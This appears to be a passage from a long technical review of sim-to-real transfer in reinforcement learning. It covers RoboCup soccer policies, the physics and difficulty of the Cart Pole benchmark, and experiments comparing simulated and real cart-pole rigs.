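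They stress this second benefit for the defender task, but the real-robot results give it little support there, with 23 goals using large robots and 21 using robots of the correct size. Their evidence comes mainly from SimRobot, where, from one of the defender starts, using the correct size cut success from 84 percent to 5 percent. On the real robots, size made the big difference on the empty field, perhaps because the two teammates were getting in each other's way.

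Realistic simulation also takes more computing time. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which robots navigated better after training in a simulator that modelled only motion than in one that also modelled forces. The advantage was greatest when training time was short.

A policy that chooses only among broad moves may also have fewer ways to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Neural networks trained in simulation to control robot swarms typically do worse on real robots than the simulation predicts, according to Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. SwarmACB, a newer method, limits the robots' choices during training. It improved the move from simulation to physical robots in experiments, according to Avi Blizovsky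 (2026) in *Less Freedom in Training, More Reliability in the Field*, a Hebrew news article. This evidence comes from swarms rather than soccer robots, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

### What the robots already knew

Labiosa and Hanna's policy relied on years of other people's work on vision and walking. When that software failed, the policy failed too. Some attempts against the defender, for example, failed because the robot didn't see the defender. Learning when to kick is also a much smaller task than learning how to kick, and these results don't show whether a robot could learn how in a crude simulation.

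The tasks were also short set pieces in which two robots worked together against at most one opponent, which never moved. Labiosa and Hanna acknowledge that this required only basic teamwork. They chose their changes to the simulator by hand and have no general rule for deciding which kinds of realism to give up. Someone starting on a different task would presumably need a lot of trial and error, on robots or in a detailed simulator, which would use up some of the time saved.

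Labiosa and Hanna describe their policies as on par with the behaviour of B-Human, a recent RoboCup champion, but they made that comparison only in SimRobot. Averaged over the six starting arrangements, the learned policy scored in 88 percent of attempts and B-Human's hand-written behaviour in 91 percent. B-Human was faster from every start, by 4 to 21 seconds on average. They don't claim that their policies could match a RoboCup team in a real game.

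### Learned decisions in a RoboCup team

A related project did use learned decisions in real matches. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes WisTex United, a joint team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Texas at Austin that competed in RoboCup's Standard Platform League, where every team uses Nao robots. In 2024 it won the Challenge Shield, the league's five-a-side division, with seven wins in eight games and 39 goals to 7. The seven-a-side division, the Champions Cup, is generally more competitive.

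The team again built on B-Human's software and replaced the part that decides what to do. It trained four separate policies and wrote rules for switching between them:

- **Positioning** took over when an upright teammate was closer to the ball.
- **Near-goal** handled a ball inside the opponents' goal box.
- **Ball duel** took over when an opponent was within half a metre of the ball.
- **Mid-field** covered everything else. It chose only the angle of a kick and left the approach and the kick itself to a B-Human skill that could already steer around obstacles.

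The team trained only the near-goal policy in SimRobot, where training a single robot on the whole field would have taken weeks. They used SimRobot for this policy because a robot near the goal needs fine control of the ball. The policy learned to bump the ball in with small sideways steps, which was quicker than kicking.

To test whether the extra detail helped, the team also trained a near-goal policy in AbstractSim and compared the two policies on real robots. Against a goalkeeper alone, the SimRobot policy scored in 9 of 10 attempts and the AbstractSim policy in 7. With a defender added, the SimRobot policy still scored in 9, but the AbstractSim policy scored in only 4. The samples are small, but they suggest that a crude simulation is no longer enough when success depends on exactly how the robot touches the ball.

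When the team ran the same comparison in SimRobot, the result was different. Against the goalkeeper, the AbstractSim policy scored in 77 of 100 attempts, compared with 62 for the policy trained in SimRobot. The two were about level once a defender was added. Anyone choosing between them based on those figures would probably have taken the worse one to the competition. The comparison with B-Human uses the same simulator, which is a reason for caution about its result.

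The match record shows that a team can win with learned decisions, but not how much the learning contributed. B-Human's software had already won the Champions Cup in 2023, and Labiosa and colleagues wrote their goalkeeper and the switching rules by hand. They also adjusted the system between games, for example by using the near-goal policy in a larger area. They beat the same opponent 2–1 in their first match and 8–0 in their last, and some of that improvement must be due to people watching the games and changing the rules.

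### What a crude simulation hides

Deng and colleagues work in the same Wisconsin laboratory, and they have given a mathematical account of what goes wrong when a simulation leaves out too much. Let φ be the rule that turns the full state of the real robot into the simplified state that the simulation uses. A Nao's state might take 30 numbers, including its joint angles, while the simulation keeps only its position and velocity. A Nao standing firmly and a Nao wobbling after a sharp turn can then look identical:

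φ(steady) = φ(wobbling) = (x, y, vₓ, v_y)

The right move is different in each case, but a policy that sees only these four numbers has to treat them alike. It also becomes harder to correct the simulator from recordings of the real robot, because the same simplified state s and action a can lead to different results. In general,

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ≠ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The previous step may indicate that the robot has just turned sharply and is probably wobbling, so Deng and colleagues gave both the policy and the simulator correction a memory of recent states and actions. Their method, ASTRA, corrects the simulator with recordings from the real robot before training the policy in it, as Hanna's earlier method did for walking Nao robots.

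The researchers tested ASTRA on a real Nao robot, which had to walk through a maze without touching the walls and, separately, kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. Uncorrected policies from the crude simulator succeeded in 27 percent of maze attempts and 7 percent of kicking attempts. ASTRA raised these rates to 73 and 56 percent. The uncorrected policies tended to cut corners, which works for a simulated point but not for a robot that sways and slips. Fifty recorded runs were enough for the maze once the researchers had added rotated and shifted copies.

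The 7 percent is much lower than Labiosa and Hanna's 27 goals in 30 attempts, but the tasks were different, and Labiosa and Hanna had already tuned their simulator's walking speeds and added noise to ball contact. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a more elaborate randomization method, which varied the ball's direction after contact among other things, reached 40 percent. A crude simulation can evidently be enough, but only after someone has found which of its errors matter, either by tuning the simulation by hand or by recording the robot.

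Keeping a robot upright is harder to simplify. Deng and colleagues also trained simulated humanoids to walk, using a model that treated everything above the legs as one rigid piece. Without correction, these policies kept a full simulated body upright for no more than 63 time steps. ASTRA kept it up for longer, but Deng and colleagues warn that memory may not make up for a model that leaves out too much.

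This approach is of little use for Cart Pole, because keeping the pole up is the entire task. A program might learn from a crude simulation where to drive the cart, but it would still need another controller to balance the pole.

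## The view that these benchmarks mostly test themselves

The researchers described so far disagree about how much detail a simulation needs, but they ran their policies on robots to find out. Most people who report a Cart Pole score never test their policies on a robot. Sceptics see a simulated benchmark as a game with its own rules, where a high score shows only that a program is good at the game. The program may also be good at controlling machines, but someone has to establish that separately.

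At a conference in Paris in December 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned about developing robot programs only in simulation. His paper *Artificial Life and Real Robots* described "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs would work well on simulated robots but fail completely on physical ones. Real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones, and Brooks thought the real world's dynamics were very hard to simulate.

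DeepMind's soccer robots showed that Brooks's warning was too strong as a prediction about all training in simulation. But that team took precautions, such as measuring its motors and varying the physics, and the warning still applies to anyone who skips them. Later sceptics have gone further and asked whether a benchmark score is good evidence even about other simulated tasks.

### Guessing a controller for Cart Pole

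A benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones if almost anything passes. Geva and Sitte made this complaint about Cart Pole in 1993. They found that a random search easily turns up working weights for a controller that relies on a weighted sum. *The Pole Balancing Problem* (Brownlee, 2005), a technical report that summarizes their work, notes that this kind of controller fails once the cart is far enough from the centre. Geva and Sitte also suggested better measures of quality than survival time, such as how quickly the pole settles and how much it swings, neither of which Gym's reward measures.

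Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured how often random weights solve Cart Pole. Their simplest neural network had no hidden layer, so eight weights connected the four inputs directly to two outputs, one for each push. The network chose the push with the larger output. They drew all the weights at random for 10,000 of these networks, ran each one for 20 episodes without training it, and averaged its scores. More than 3 percent averaged above 195 out of a possible 200 in the older version of the task, which counts as solving it.

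The eight weights do the work of only four. If a and b are the weights leading to the two outputs and s is the list of four inputs, the network pushes right whenever

(a − b) · s > 0

Doubling a − b doesn't change any push, so only the direction of this four-number vector matters. Because the random draws cover all directions evenly, roughly 3 percent of all directions solve Cart Pole.

The share of random networks that succeed measures difficulty because it determines how long guessing takes. If the share is p, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is

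1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the average wait for a success is 1/p guesses. With p at 3 percent, the wait is about 33 guesses, and 100 guesses have a 95 percent chance of including a solution. Testing 33 networks for 20 episodes each takes about 670 episodes, and one could abandon most of the bad ones after an episode or two. A learning algorithm that needs several hundred episodes to master Cart Pole has therefore not clearly beaten guesswork.

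The same procedure doesn't make every task look easy. In Gym's Pendulum task, where the program must swing a hanging pendulum upright, the best random network of any size averaged −635, well below the −140 that counts as solving it.

But a low share doesn't prove that a task is hard to learn. Large networks have so many weights that guessing rarely works, yet a learning algorithm can succeed by making many small improvements. Oller and colleagues looked for signs of this by sorting their Cart Pole networks by score. The scores rose smoothly from worst to best, which suggests that gradual learning should also work well. They called the task trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms.

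### Simple methods on harder tasks

Cart Pole may not be the only benchmark that is easier than it looks. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020), a blog post prompted by similar results, quotes researchers who suspected that many Atari video games look harder than they are because the leading learning methods happen to play them badly.

Gym's locomotion tasks gave a similar result. In these tasks, figures simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, such as a one-legged Hopper and a full Humanoid, have to move forward as fast as they can. Researchers commonly trained neural networks with thousands of weights to do this. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran and colleagues showed that linear policies, which only take weighted sums of the inputs, could also learn the tasks. They also warned that every attempt began from nearly the same position, so a policy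 could learn one narrow path of movement and little else.

A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, simplified the learning as well. Their method makes random changes δₖ to the policy's weights M, tries each change in both directions, and then updates the weights:

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σₖ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ

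r is the total reward from one attempt, ν sets the size of the changes, and α sets the size of the update. The sum covers b changes, and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. If adding a change gives a higher reward than subtracting it, the weights move towards that change. By the field's usual standards, this method needed about as much practice as the best published algorithms, or less. On the Humanoid task, its best policy averaged 11,600 points, more than any result the team had found in the literature.

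Mania and colleagues then tested their own method with 100 random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Researchers usually reported results from fewer than ten, and often from only three. Training succeeded about 70 percent of the time on five of the six tasks, but only 20 percent on the sixth. With a 70 percent success rate, someone who runs three seeds has about a one in three chance of seeing no failures. In some runs the Humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The team reached the "uncomfortable conclusion" that researchers couldn't tell from the field's usual tests whether a method was solving the problem it was meant to solve.

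Ben Recht, one of the three, argued more bluntly in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks had more to do with exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk. The odd gaits fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the team never tried them on a robot. Walking might also need less elaborate control than people had assumed.

Later work supports both ideas. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* compared three evolutionary methods with three standard learning algorithms. The evolutionary methods solved Cart Pole almost at once and found good linear policies for many other tasks. The standard algorithms used much larger networks and did better only on the hardest MuJoCo tasks. Since the evolutionary methods could use up to ten times as many simulated steps, the comparison is better evidence that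 simple solutions exist than that evolution finds them efficiently.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, dispensed with sensors altogether. Each joint simply followed a wave,

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where q is the joint's target position, θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and another while it bears weight, and a search chooses the remaining numbers. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, this controller did roughly as well across five MuJoCo tasks as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. It didn't match SAC, the strongest algorithm they tried.

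They then trained both SAC and the wave controller in a simulation of a cat-sized four-legged robot and ran both on the real robot. SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation and 0.04 on the robot, while the wave controller walked at 0.55 and 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors couldn't usefully follow. The ranking reversed on hardware, as it had for WisTex United's two policies for scoring near the goal against a goalkeeper.

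Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained without randomization, and their simulator left out the motors' dynamics. Engineers who favour accurate physics and added noise would have expected SAC's policy to fail under those conditions. The experiment therefore casts doubt on rankings from an uncorrected simulator, and much less on simulation in general. MuJoCo doesn't seem to prevent transfer to real robots either. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of training tasks, includes most of the DeepMind Control Suite, an older set of benchmarks, as entry-level exercises. It also has tasks for specific robots, including the OP3 and the T1, and its developers report zero-shot transfer to real robots from many of their robotics tasks.

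### Two versions of the same robot

A benchmark hard enough to separate methods can still mislead if the ranking depends on details that nobody meant to test. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, checked this with two versions of the Hopper, one from Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite. In both, a one-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo has to hop forward. DeepMind's robot has an extra joint in its torso. It also earns nothing once it falls, but the attempt continues, whereas Gym rewards the robot for staying upright and ends the attempt when it falls.

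The experiments used 30 seeds per algorithm. On Gym's Hopper, two methods that learn to predict the simulation's behaviour did at least as well as SAC. On DeepMind's version, both earned no reward, while SAC struggled but earned some. A researcher who used only Gym's version could easily have concluded that learning to predict helps with hopping.

Ending attempts early explains only part of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed that rule from Gym's version, one of the predictive methods struggled, but the other and SAC scored about as well as before. A newer predictive method does well on DeepMind's Hopper, so the result doesn't apply to predictive methods in general. The team concluded that the two Hoppers "do not even seem to be representative of each other."

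An extra joint and a different reward do make a different task, but researchers choose benchmarks by descriptions such as "legged robot", and here the description was a poor guide to which methods would work. If a score doesn't carry over from one simulated Hopper to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a physical robot without further evidence.

### Advantages that only a simulator offers

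*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) is the most recent version of the sceptical case. The paper distinguishes two goals. Some researchers want the best possible policy for a particular simulation, for example to find strong moves in Go. Others use a simulator as a stand-in for a setting where the agent must learn while it works, in one environment that nobody can copy or rewind. Both goals are legitimate, but methods that suit the first can be impossible to use for the second.

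In Cart Pole, a program can practise on a thousand carts at once, and the simulator puts the pole back upright after each fall. The researcher can also try dozens of settings for the learning algorithm and keep only the best. On a working machine, every failed trial takes time and may cause damage. Mania and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018, asking why researchers left out the attempts used for tuning when they reported how quickly an algorithm learned.

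Vandergrift and colleagues tested one fast algorithm, PQN, on a simplified Atari game. It learned much more slowly with a single copy of the game than with 128 copies, and they had to adjust how often it updated to recover its performance. In one of their learning curves, performance climbs and then collapses. The result is still good if the best policy can be saved along the way, but not for a machine that has to keep learning on the job.

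Their argument concerns learning methods. They explicitly exclude training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a robot, so DeepMind's soccer robots are not a counterexample. The argument is more relevant to cases like Jervis and Fallside's, where the controller learned from scratch on the physical rig.

One response is to build benchmarks that test learning more precisely, even if they resemble no real machine. Once several methods reach Cart Pole's maximum of 500 points, the score can't show which is better. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) first choose a policy, then construct a noisy system for which that policy is provably the best. Because the best policy is known, a researcher can measure exactly how far an algorithm falls short of it. This approach largely accepts the sceptics' description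 of a benchmark as a game.

### Tuning in simulated soccer

In soccer, the equivalent criticism is that teams learn to beat a particular simulator and particular opponents. *RoboCup Simulation Leagues* (Budden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports signs of the latter in the 2D league, where many teams had been testing themselves against Agent2D, a freely available starter program. In 2012, the ranking of the top eight teams by true strength had a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking by goal difference against Agent2D, though this could simply mean that strong teams beat everyone heavily.

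The correlation then fell to 0.55 in 2013 and 0.57 in 2014, as teams began tuning their play against the programs that leading teams published after each competition. The top four teams' average margin against Agent2D also shrank between those two years. These teams were apparently getting better at beating known rivals but not at beating opponents in general. Human clubs also prepare for particular opponents, but they can't play a rival's exact team thousands of times before a match.

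There is less evidence about tuning to a simulator's physics. SimSpark had forgiving physics and gave players exact readings of their joints, and a walk could come to depend on both. The 3D league's switch to MuJoCo might have shown how much teams relied on these features, but the league changed the robot at the same time. Benz and colleagues had to redesign parts of their software, but the same program can now play in either simulator once someone specifies the robot. Their code as a whole was evidently not tied to SimSpark, though a particular walk or kick could still have been.

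### Uses that survive the criticism

Even an easy benchmark can catch mistakes. Suppose sound learning code passes Cart Pole in 99 runs out of 100, and badly broken code passes in 10. A failure is then 90 times as likely with broken code as with sound code, so it is strong evidence of a bug. A pass is only about ten times as likely with sound code as with broken code. If two sound methods each pass 99 times in 100, the benchmark gives no reason to prefer either one. Mania and colleagues accept this use, and say that simulated control problems are fine in principle for "beta testing new ideas".

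In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) agrees with the sceptics that chasing scores can lead researchers to fit their methods to a benchmark's quirks. But Castro also argues, using a set of Atari games as an example, that a benchmark can still help researchers understand how agents learn even when scores have little room to rise. Cart Pole could do the same, because it runs so quickly that a researcher can change one part of an algorithm and repeat the training hundreds of times.

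Repetition is also the best argument for simulated soccer. Match results are partly luck, and teams can't always be ranked in a simple order, since team A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. To find the true order of the top eight teams in the 2D league, Budden and colleagues had each of the 28 possible pairs play about 1,000 games. At ten minutes a match, physical robots would need more than six months of non-stop play on one field to complete those roughly 28,000 games.

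They then compared the true order with RoboCup's official results by adding up how many places each team was out of position:

d = Σᵢ |official rankᵢ − true rankᵢ|

For eight teams, d is 0 for a perfect match and averages 21 for a random order. The official results had a d of 12 in both 2012 and 2013. The researchers proposed a format in which every team plays every other team once, and four final games then decide the order of neighbouring places. They calculated that this would have reduced d to 4 in 2012 and 6 in 2013. RoboCup adopted the format in 2014, and d was about 4 that year.

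A sceptic can accept all of this, because it ranks teams only at simulated soccer. But the lesson about tournaments may also apply outside simulation. It depends on how much luck decides each match rather than on how the players move, so a short knockout would probably misplace teams in a physical league with similarly unpredictable results.

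## Does the physics left out of Cart Pole change the control problem?

Whether a Cart Pole score applies to a real cart and pole depends partly on physics. The simulation's physics consists of two equations, from which one can work out how hard the simulated pole is to balance and which forces are missing. Several research groups have also run policies on laboratory rigs, some after adding the missing forces to the simulation.

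### The equations and the constants

*safe-control-gym* (2021), a paper on a set of test tasks for safe learning, gives the frictionless equations of motion. In a slightly rearranged form, they are

θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m_p l θ̇² sin θ)/(m_c + m_p)] / [l(4/3 − m_p cos² θ/(m_c + m_p))]

ẍ = [F + m_p l(θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)] / (m_c + m_p)

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle from the vertical in radians, and F is the push. One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration. The masses of the cart and pole are m_c and m_p, l is half the pole's length, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The term g sin θ makes a leaning pole lean further. A push towards the lean counters this by moving the cart back under the pole. The cart's acceleration depends partly on the pole, which pulls on the cart as it swings.

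Gym's cart weighs 1 kilogram. Its pole weighs 0.1 kilograms and has a half-length of 0.5 metres. Every push is 10 newtons. The program calculates the accelerations of the cart and pole, multiplies them by the step length of 0.02 seconds and adds the results to the velocities. It updates the positions in the same way, using the old velocities, and stops the attempt when the pole tilts past 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

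This way of stepping forward, called Euler's method, adds a little energy at each step. Bantel (2023) found in the master's thesis *Simulation meets Real-World* that a pole hanging in the simulation soon swings upright without a push. The error does little harm in ordinary Cart Pole, because the attempt ends before the pole has gained much energy. Gym has an option to update the positions from the new velocities, which keeps the simulation stable at the same step length.

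### What a real rig adds

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) uses a rig at North Carolina State University. Its cart weighs about as much as Gym's, but the two set-ups have little else in common.

| | Gym's Cart Pole | Xu and Tran's rig |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1 kg | 0.94 kg |
| Pole | 0.1 kg, half-length 0.5 m | 0.23 kg, half-length 0.33 m |
| What the policy sets | A 10 N push, left or right | A motor voltage from −10 to 10 V |
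| Time between decisions | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |
| Room on either side of the centre | 2.4 m | 0.2 m (the limit in training) |
| Friction | None | At the hinge and along the rail |

On the rig, the policy sets a motor voltage rather than a force, and the faster the motor turns, the less force that voltage produces. Xu and Tran's figures imply that 10 volts push a stationary cart with about 17 newtons. At half a metre per second, the same voltage produces only about 13 newtons, and damping along the rail cancels nearly 3 of those. In Gym, a push is 10 newtons at any speed.

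The cart also reaches the end of its track sooner on a rig. To hold the pole at a constant lean θ_b, a controller must keep accelerating the cart at g tan θ_b (*Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, 2015). If an angle sensor is one degree out, a controller that relies on it alone will hold the pole one degree off vertical, and the cart will accelerate at 0.17 metres per second squared. The cart will take 5.3 seconds to cover Gym's 2.4 metres, but only 1.5 seconds to cover 20 centimetres.

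Gym gives the policy exact velocities, but many rigs measure only positions and estimate velocities from the change between readings. Bantel's rig divides a full turn of the pole into 4,096 steps of about 0.09 degrees. At 50 readings per second, a difference of one step in the angle changes the estimated speed of the pole by more than 4 degrees per second. The pole also keeps falling during the time it takes to take a reading, send it to a computer and choose a voltage.

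### Florian's correction to the friction

The 1983 version of Cart Pole did include friction. According to the equations reproduced in *A Hierarchical Approach to Designing Approximate Reasoning-Based Controllers for Dynamic Physical Systems* (2013), the track resists the cart with a force of

μ_c sgn(ẋ)

where μ_c is the coefficient of friction and sgn(ẋ) is 1 or −1, depending on which way the cart is moving. But dry friction also depends on how hard the cart presses on the track, and a swinging pole changes that. Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, corrected the commonly used equations. In the corrected form, the friction is

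μ_c N sgn(ẋ), with N = (m_c + m_p)g − m_p l(θ̈ sin θ + θ̇² cos θ)

N is the upward force of the track on the cart, and the formula assumes that the cart stays on the track. Imperial College London's *The Inverted Pendulum (or the Cart-Pole System)*, a programming exercise, uses these equations and notes that they reduce to the frictionless ones when both friction coefficients are zero. Gym's Cart Pole has no friction, so Florian's correction makes no difference to it.

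The correction matters to anyone who wants to put friction back. With Gym's masses, N is about 10.8 newtons when the pole is upright and still. A friction coefficient of 0.1 should produce about 1.1 newtons of friction, but the older formula gives 0.1 newtons. A larger μ_c fixes that error but can't reproduce the effect of the pole's movement on N. That effect is typically only a few percent while the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright, but a pole that falls from upright and swings through the bottom raises N by about 27 percent. The correction is therefore more important for swing-up, a harder task in which the pole starts hanging and the controller has to get it upright.

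*Approximate Kalman Filter Q-Learning for Continuous State-Space MDPs* (2013) used the corrected equations in a version of Cart Pole that added a random force of up to 2 newtons to the controller's 5-newton pushes.

Dry friction can also disrupt a controller that wasn't designed for it. In Wolfram's *Linear Quadratic Regulator Control of an Inverted Pendulum with Friction*, a standard linear controller returns the pole to upright when friction grows with speed, which the controller's model allows for. Dry friction isn't in the model, and it leaves the cart oscillating around its target position.

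Friction of this size is still unlikely to overpower the controller. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), one Cart Pole test includes dry friction and a track that rises and falls by two centimetres, neither of which is in the controller's model. With the paper's values, friction and the uneven track together exert at most about 3 newtons, while the controller can push with up to 10.

### Why the simulated pole is easy to balance

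Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, cos θ is almost 1, and the terms with θ̇² are tiny. The first equation then shrinks to

θ̈ ≈ λ²θ − b

with

λ = √(g / [l(4/3 − m_p/(m_c + m_p))]) = √(9.8/0.621) ≈ 3.97 per second

b = [F/(m_c + m_p)] / 0.621 ≈ 14.6 radians per second squared

The rate λ determines how fast a tilt grows if nothing corrects it, and b is the angular acceleration that a push produces. At 12 degrees (0.21 radians), where Gym ends the attempt, gravity accelerates the pole by λ²θ, or about 3.3 radians per second squared. Even there, a push produces more than four times as much acceleration as gravity. A policy that receives the exact state and acts at once has much more force available than it needs, so it isn't surprising that about 3 percent of randomly weighted networks can balance the pole.

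Without a push, the tilt follows

θ(t) = Ae^(λt) + Be^(−λt)

where A and B depend on how the pole starts. A pole released from rest takes a moment to get going. If it is already falling at the matching speed (θ̇ = λθ), B is zero and the tilt grows exponentially from the start. The table shows how much the tilt grows in each case.

| Time without a response | Released from rest | Already falling at the matching speed |
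|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s (one step in Gym) | 0.3% | 8% |
| 0.1 s | 8% | 49% |
| 0.2 s | 33% | 121% |

Missing one step hardly matters. But if the cart takes 0.2 seconds to respond, a pole already falling at this speed will pass 12 degrees before the cart moves unless it is within about 5.4 degrees of upright when the sensors detect it.

### What delay and noise do together

A controller can partly make up for a known delay by predicting where the pole is now. The quantity to predict is z = θ + θ̇/λ, which combines the pole's tilt and speed into the part of its motion that grows. If the latest reading is d seconds old, the current value is

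z(t) = e^(λd) z(t − d) − (1/λ) ∫ e^(λ(t − s)) b(s) ds

where the integral runs from t − d to t. It adds up the effects of the pushes since the reading, so the controller has to remember what it did. Perfect memory still doesn't help with errors in the old reading, which the factor e^(λd) multiplies. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, an error of half a degree in z becomes 1.1 degrees. With half a second, it becomes 3.6 degrees.

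A controller that only weights the delayed angle and angular velocity, without predicting, cannot keep Gym's pole up if the delay exceeds √2/λ, or about 0.36 seconds, whatever weights it uses.

This is a good reason to take pole balancing seriously as a model of unstable machines. Many such machines have some tilt, drift or error that grows at a rate λ, and a controller that responds after a delay d. During the delay, the error grows by a factor of e^(λd), which depends only on the product of λ and d, so a slow machine with a long delay can be as hard to steady as a fast one with a short delay. If a person balancing objects on a fingertip takes 0.2 seconds to react, the tilt of a 1.2-metre broom roughly doubles before the hand moves, while that of an 18-centimetre pencil grows about sixfold.

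Control theorists have emphasized these limits. Gunter Stein's lecture "Respect the Unstable" is a well-known warning to engineers about unstable systems, and Yoke Peng Leong and John Doyle have used stick balancing to explain the theory.

The argument is much weaker for Gym's version of the task. Its readings are exact and never more than one step old, so λd is at most 0.08 and there is no measurement error to multiply. Gym's pole is unstable, but the simulation leaves out most of what makes unstable machines hard to control. Delaying the readings by ten steps and adding some noise would take a few lines of code, and would probably do more than adding friction to make Cart Pole a useful model of such machines. Real rigs have both delay and friction. *Time Delay and Feedback Control of an Inverted Pendulum* (Campbell, Crawford and Morris, 2007) studies delay on a real cart with stick-slip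 friction, which means the cart stays still until the force on it is large enough and then moves suddenly.

### Balancing a real pole

Bantel started with a frictionless simulation close to Gym's, but with the masses, lengths and force of a commercial rig and the option of not pushing the cart. Bantel trained policies in this simulation with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, and ran them on the rig for ten seconds at a time.

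Some policies trained in simulation without friction kept the real pole up for the full ten seconds, so the simulation doesn't need friction for a policy to learn to balance. But policies with similar scores in simulation behaved very differently on the rig. One held the pole up and stayed near the middle of the track. Another let the cart drift to the left until it had to turn back, and the pole fell. To stop the drift, this policy needed to tip the pole to the other side, and Bantel thinks friction probably prevented that.

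The motor became important when Bantel let policies choose how hard to push, from 1 to 4 newtons in either direction. Bantel first guessed that motor settings of 100, 150, 200 and 250 would produce these forces, and they worked well. When Bantel spaced the settings evenly instead, the same policy did much worse, and some policies couldn't keep the pole up. The motor's force doesn't rise in proportion to its setting, and at low settings the cart doesn't move.

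Bantel then measured the missing physics. He recorded how fast the cart accelerated at each motor setting, and how it slowed down when he shoved it by hand with the motor off. To test each version of the simulation, Bantel took ten policies and divided each one's reward on the rig by its reward in simulation. A ratio of 1 meant that the simulation had predicted the reward correctly, whether or not the policy was good. A model in which cart friction grows with speed predicted the rewards very badly. Constant dry friction came closer, and adding damping for the pole improved the match again. When Bantel also varied that damping by up to 6 percent during training, the average ratio was 1, but varying it by 12 percent was too much.

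Bantel tried using a program to work out the rig's properties from recordings of its ordinary movements, but the fit produced impossible results, including negative values for quantities that can't be negative, so the measurements were still necessary.

Every version with the measured motor force also included some form of friction, so we can't tell from these tests which of the two omissions did more harm. The simulation came closest to the rig when it included the measured motor force, dry friction and damping for the pole. Bantel, Domanski and Pflüger (2024) turned the improved simulation into a replacement for Gym's Cart Pole. Their paper, *High-Fidelity Simulation of a Cartpole for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "a rare example of closing the reality gap".

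Xu and Tran's comparison is more direct. They trained one policy in a detailed simulation of their rig and another in a linear approximation, using the same kind of network and learning algorithm for both. The linear version left out damping at the hinge and along the rail, as well as some of the rotating parts' inertia, but kept the motor's loss of force at speed. They trained each policy until it could reliably balance the simulated pole for 20 seconds.

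Each policy then had five runs on the rig. The policy from the linear simulation failed in three, once because the pole fell and twice because the cart ran out of track. In the other two runs it kept the pole up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed simulation held the pole steady and recovered from taps that tilted it up to about 14 degrees off vertical. It recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other.

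Xu and Tran think the missing damping along the rail was one of the main causes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the policy from the linear simulation also balanced the pole in the detailed simulation, where the damping was present. It had much less margin for error, though, recovering from 20 percent of the roughly 81,000 starting states Xu and Tran tried there, compared with 57 percent for the policy from the detailed simulation. Noise, delay or some other difference on the real rig may have been enough to make it fail. Modelling the damping seems to have helped mainly by producing a policy that could tolerate the remaining errors. Since only one policy of each kind was tested on the rig, some of the difference could also be luck in training.

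Balancing learned in simulation also works on a robot that isn't confined to a track. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) describes a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright, like a pole on a cart, while it drives around obstacles. A policy trained only in simulation did this on the real robot without further training. It usually passed obstacles on the same side as in simulation, though the researchers didn't expect the exact paths to match.

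### Swinging the pole up

Balancing the pole is easier than swinging it up. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, simple linear control is enough for balancing, while swing-up requires nonlinear control. The cart and pole also move much faster during swing-up, so friction and the motor's limits have more effect.

A few policies learned to swing the pole up in Bantel's frictionless simulation, but most of them struggled to raise it on the real rig. Some eventually succeeded, but took more than ten seconds. After Bantel added measured friction and motor force to the simulation, a policy trained in it got the real pole upright in less than five seconds. When someone knocked the pole over, the policy needed only one swing to bring it back up. Bantel concluded that friction matters much more for swing-up than for balancing. However, Bantel also had to change the learning settings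 to get any policy to work in the more realistic simulation, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the added physics.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a second project on the North Carolina rig, with one policy to swing the pole up and another to balance it. The balancing policy, trained in the detailed simulation without any randomization, again worked on the rig straight away.

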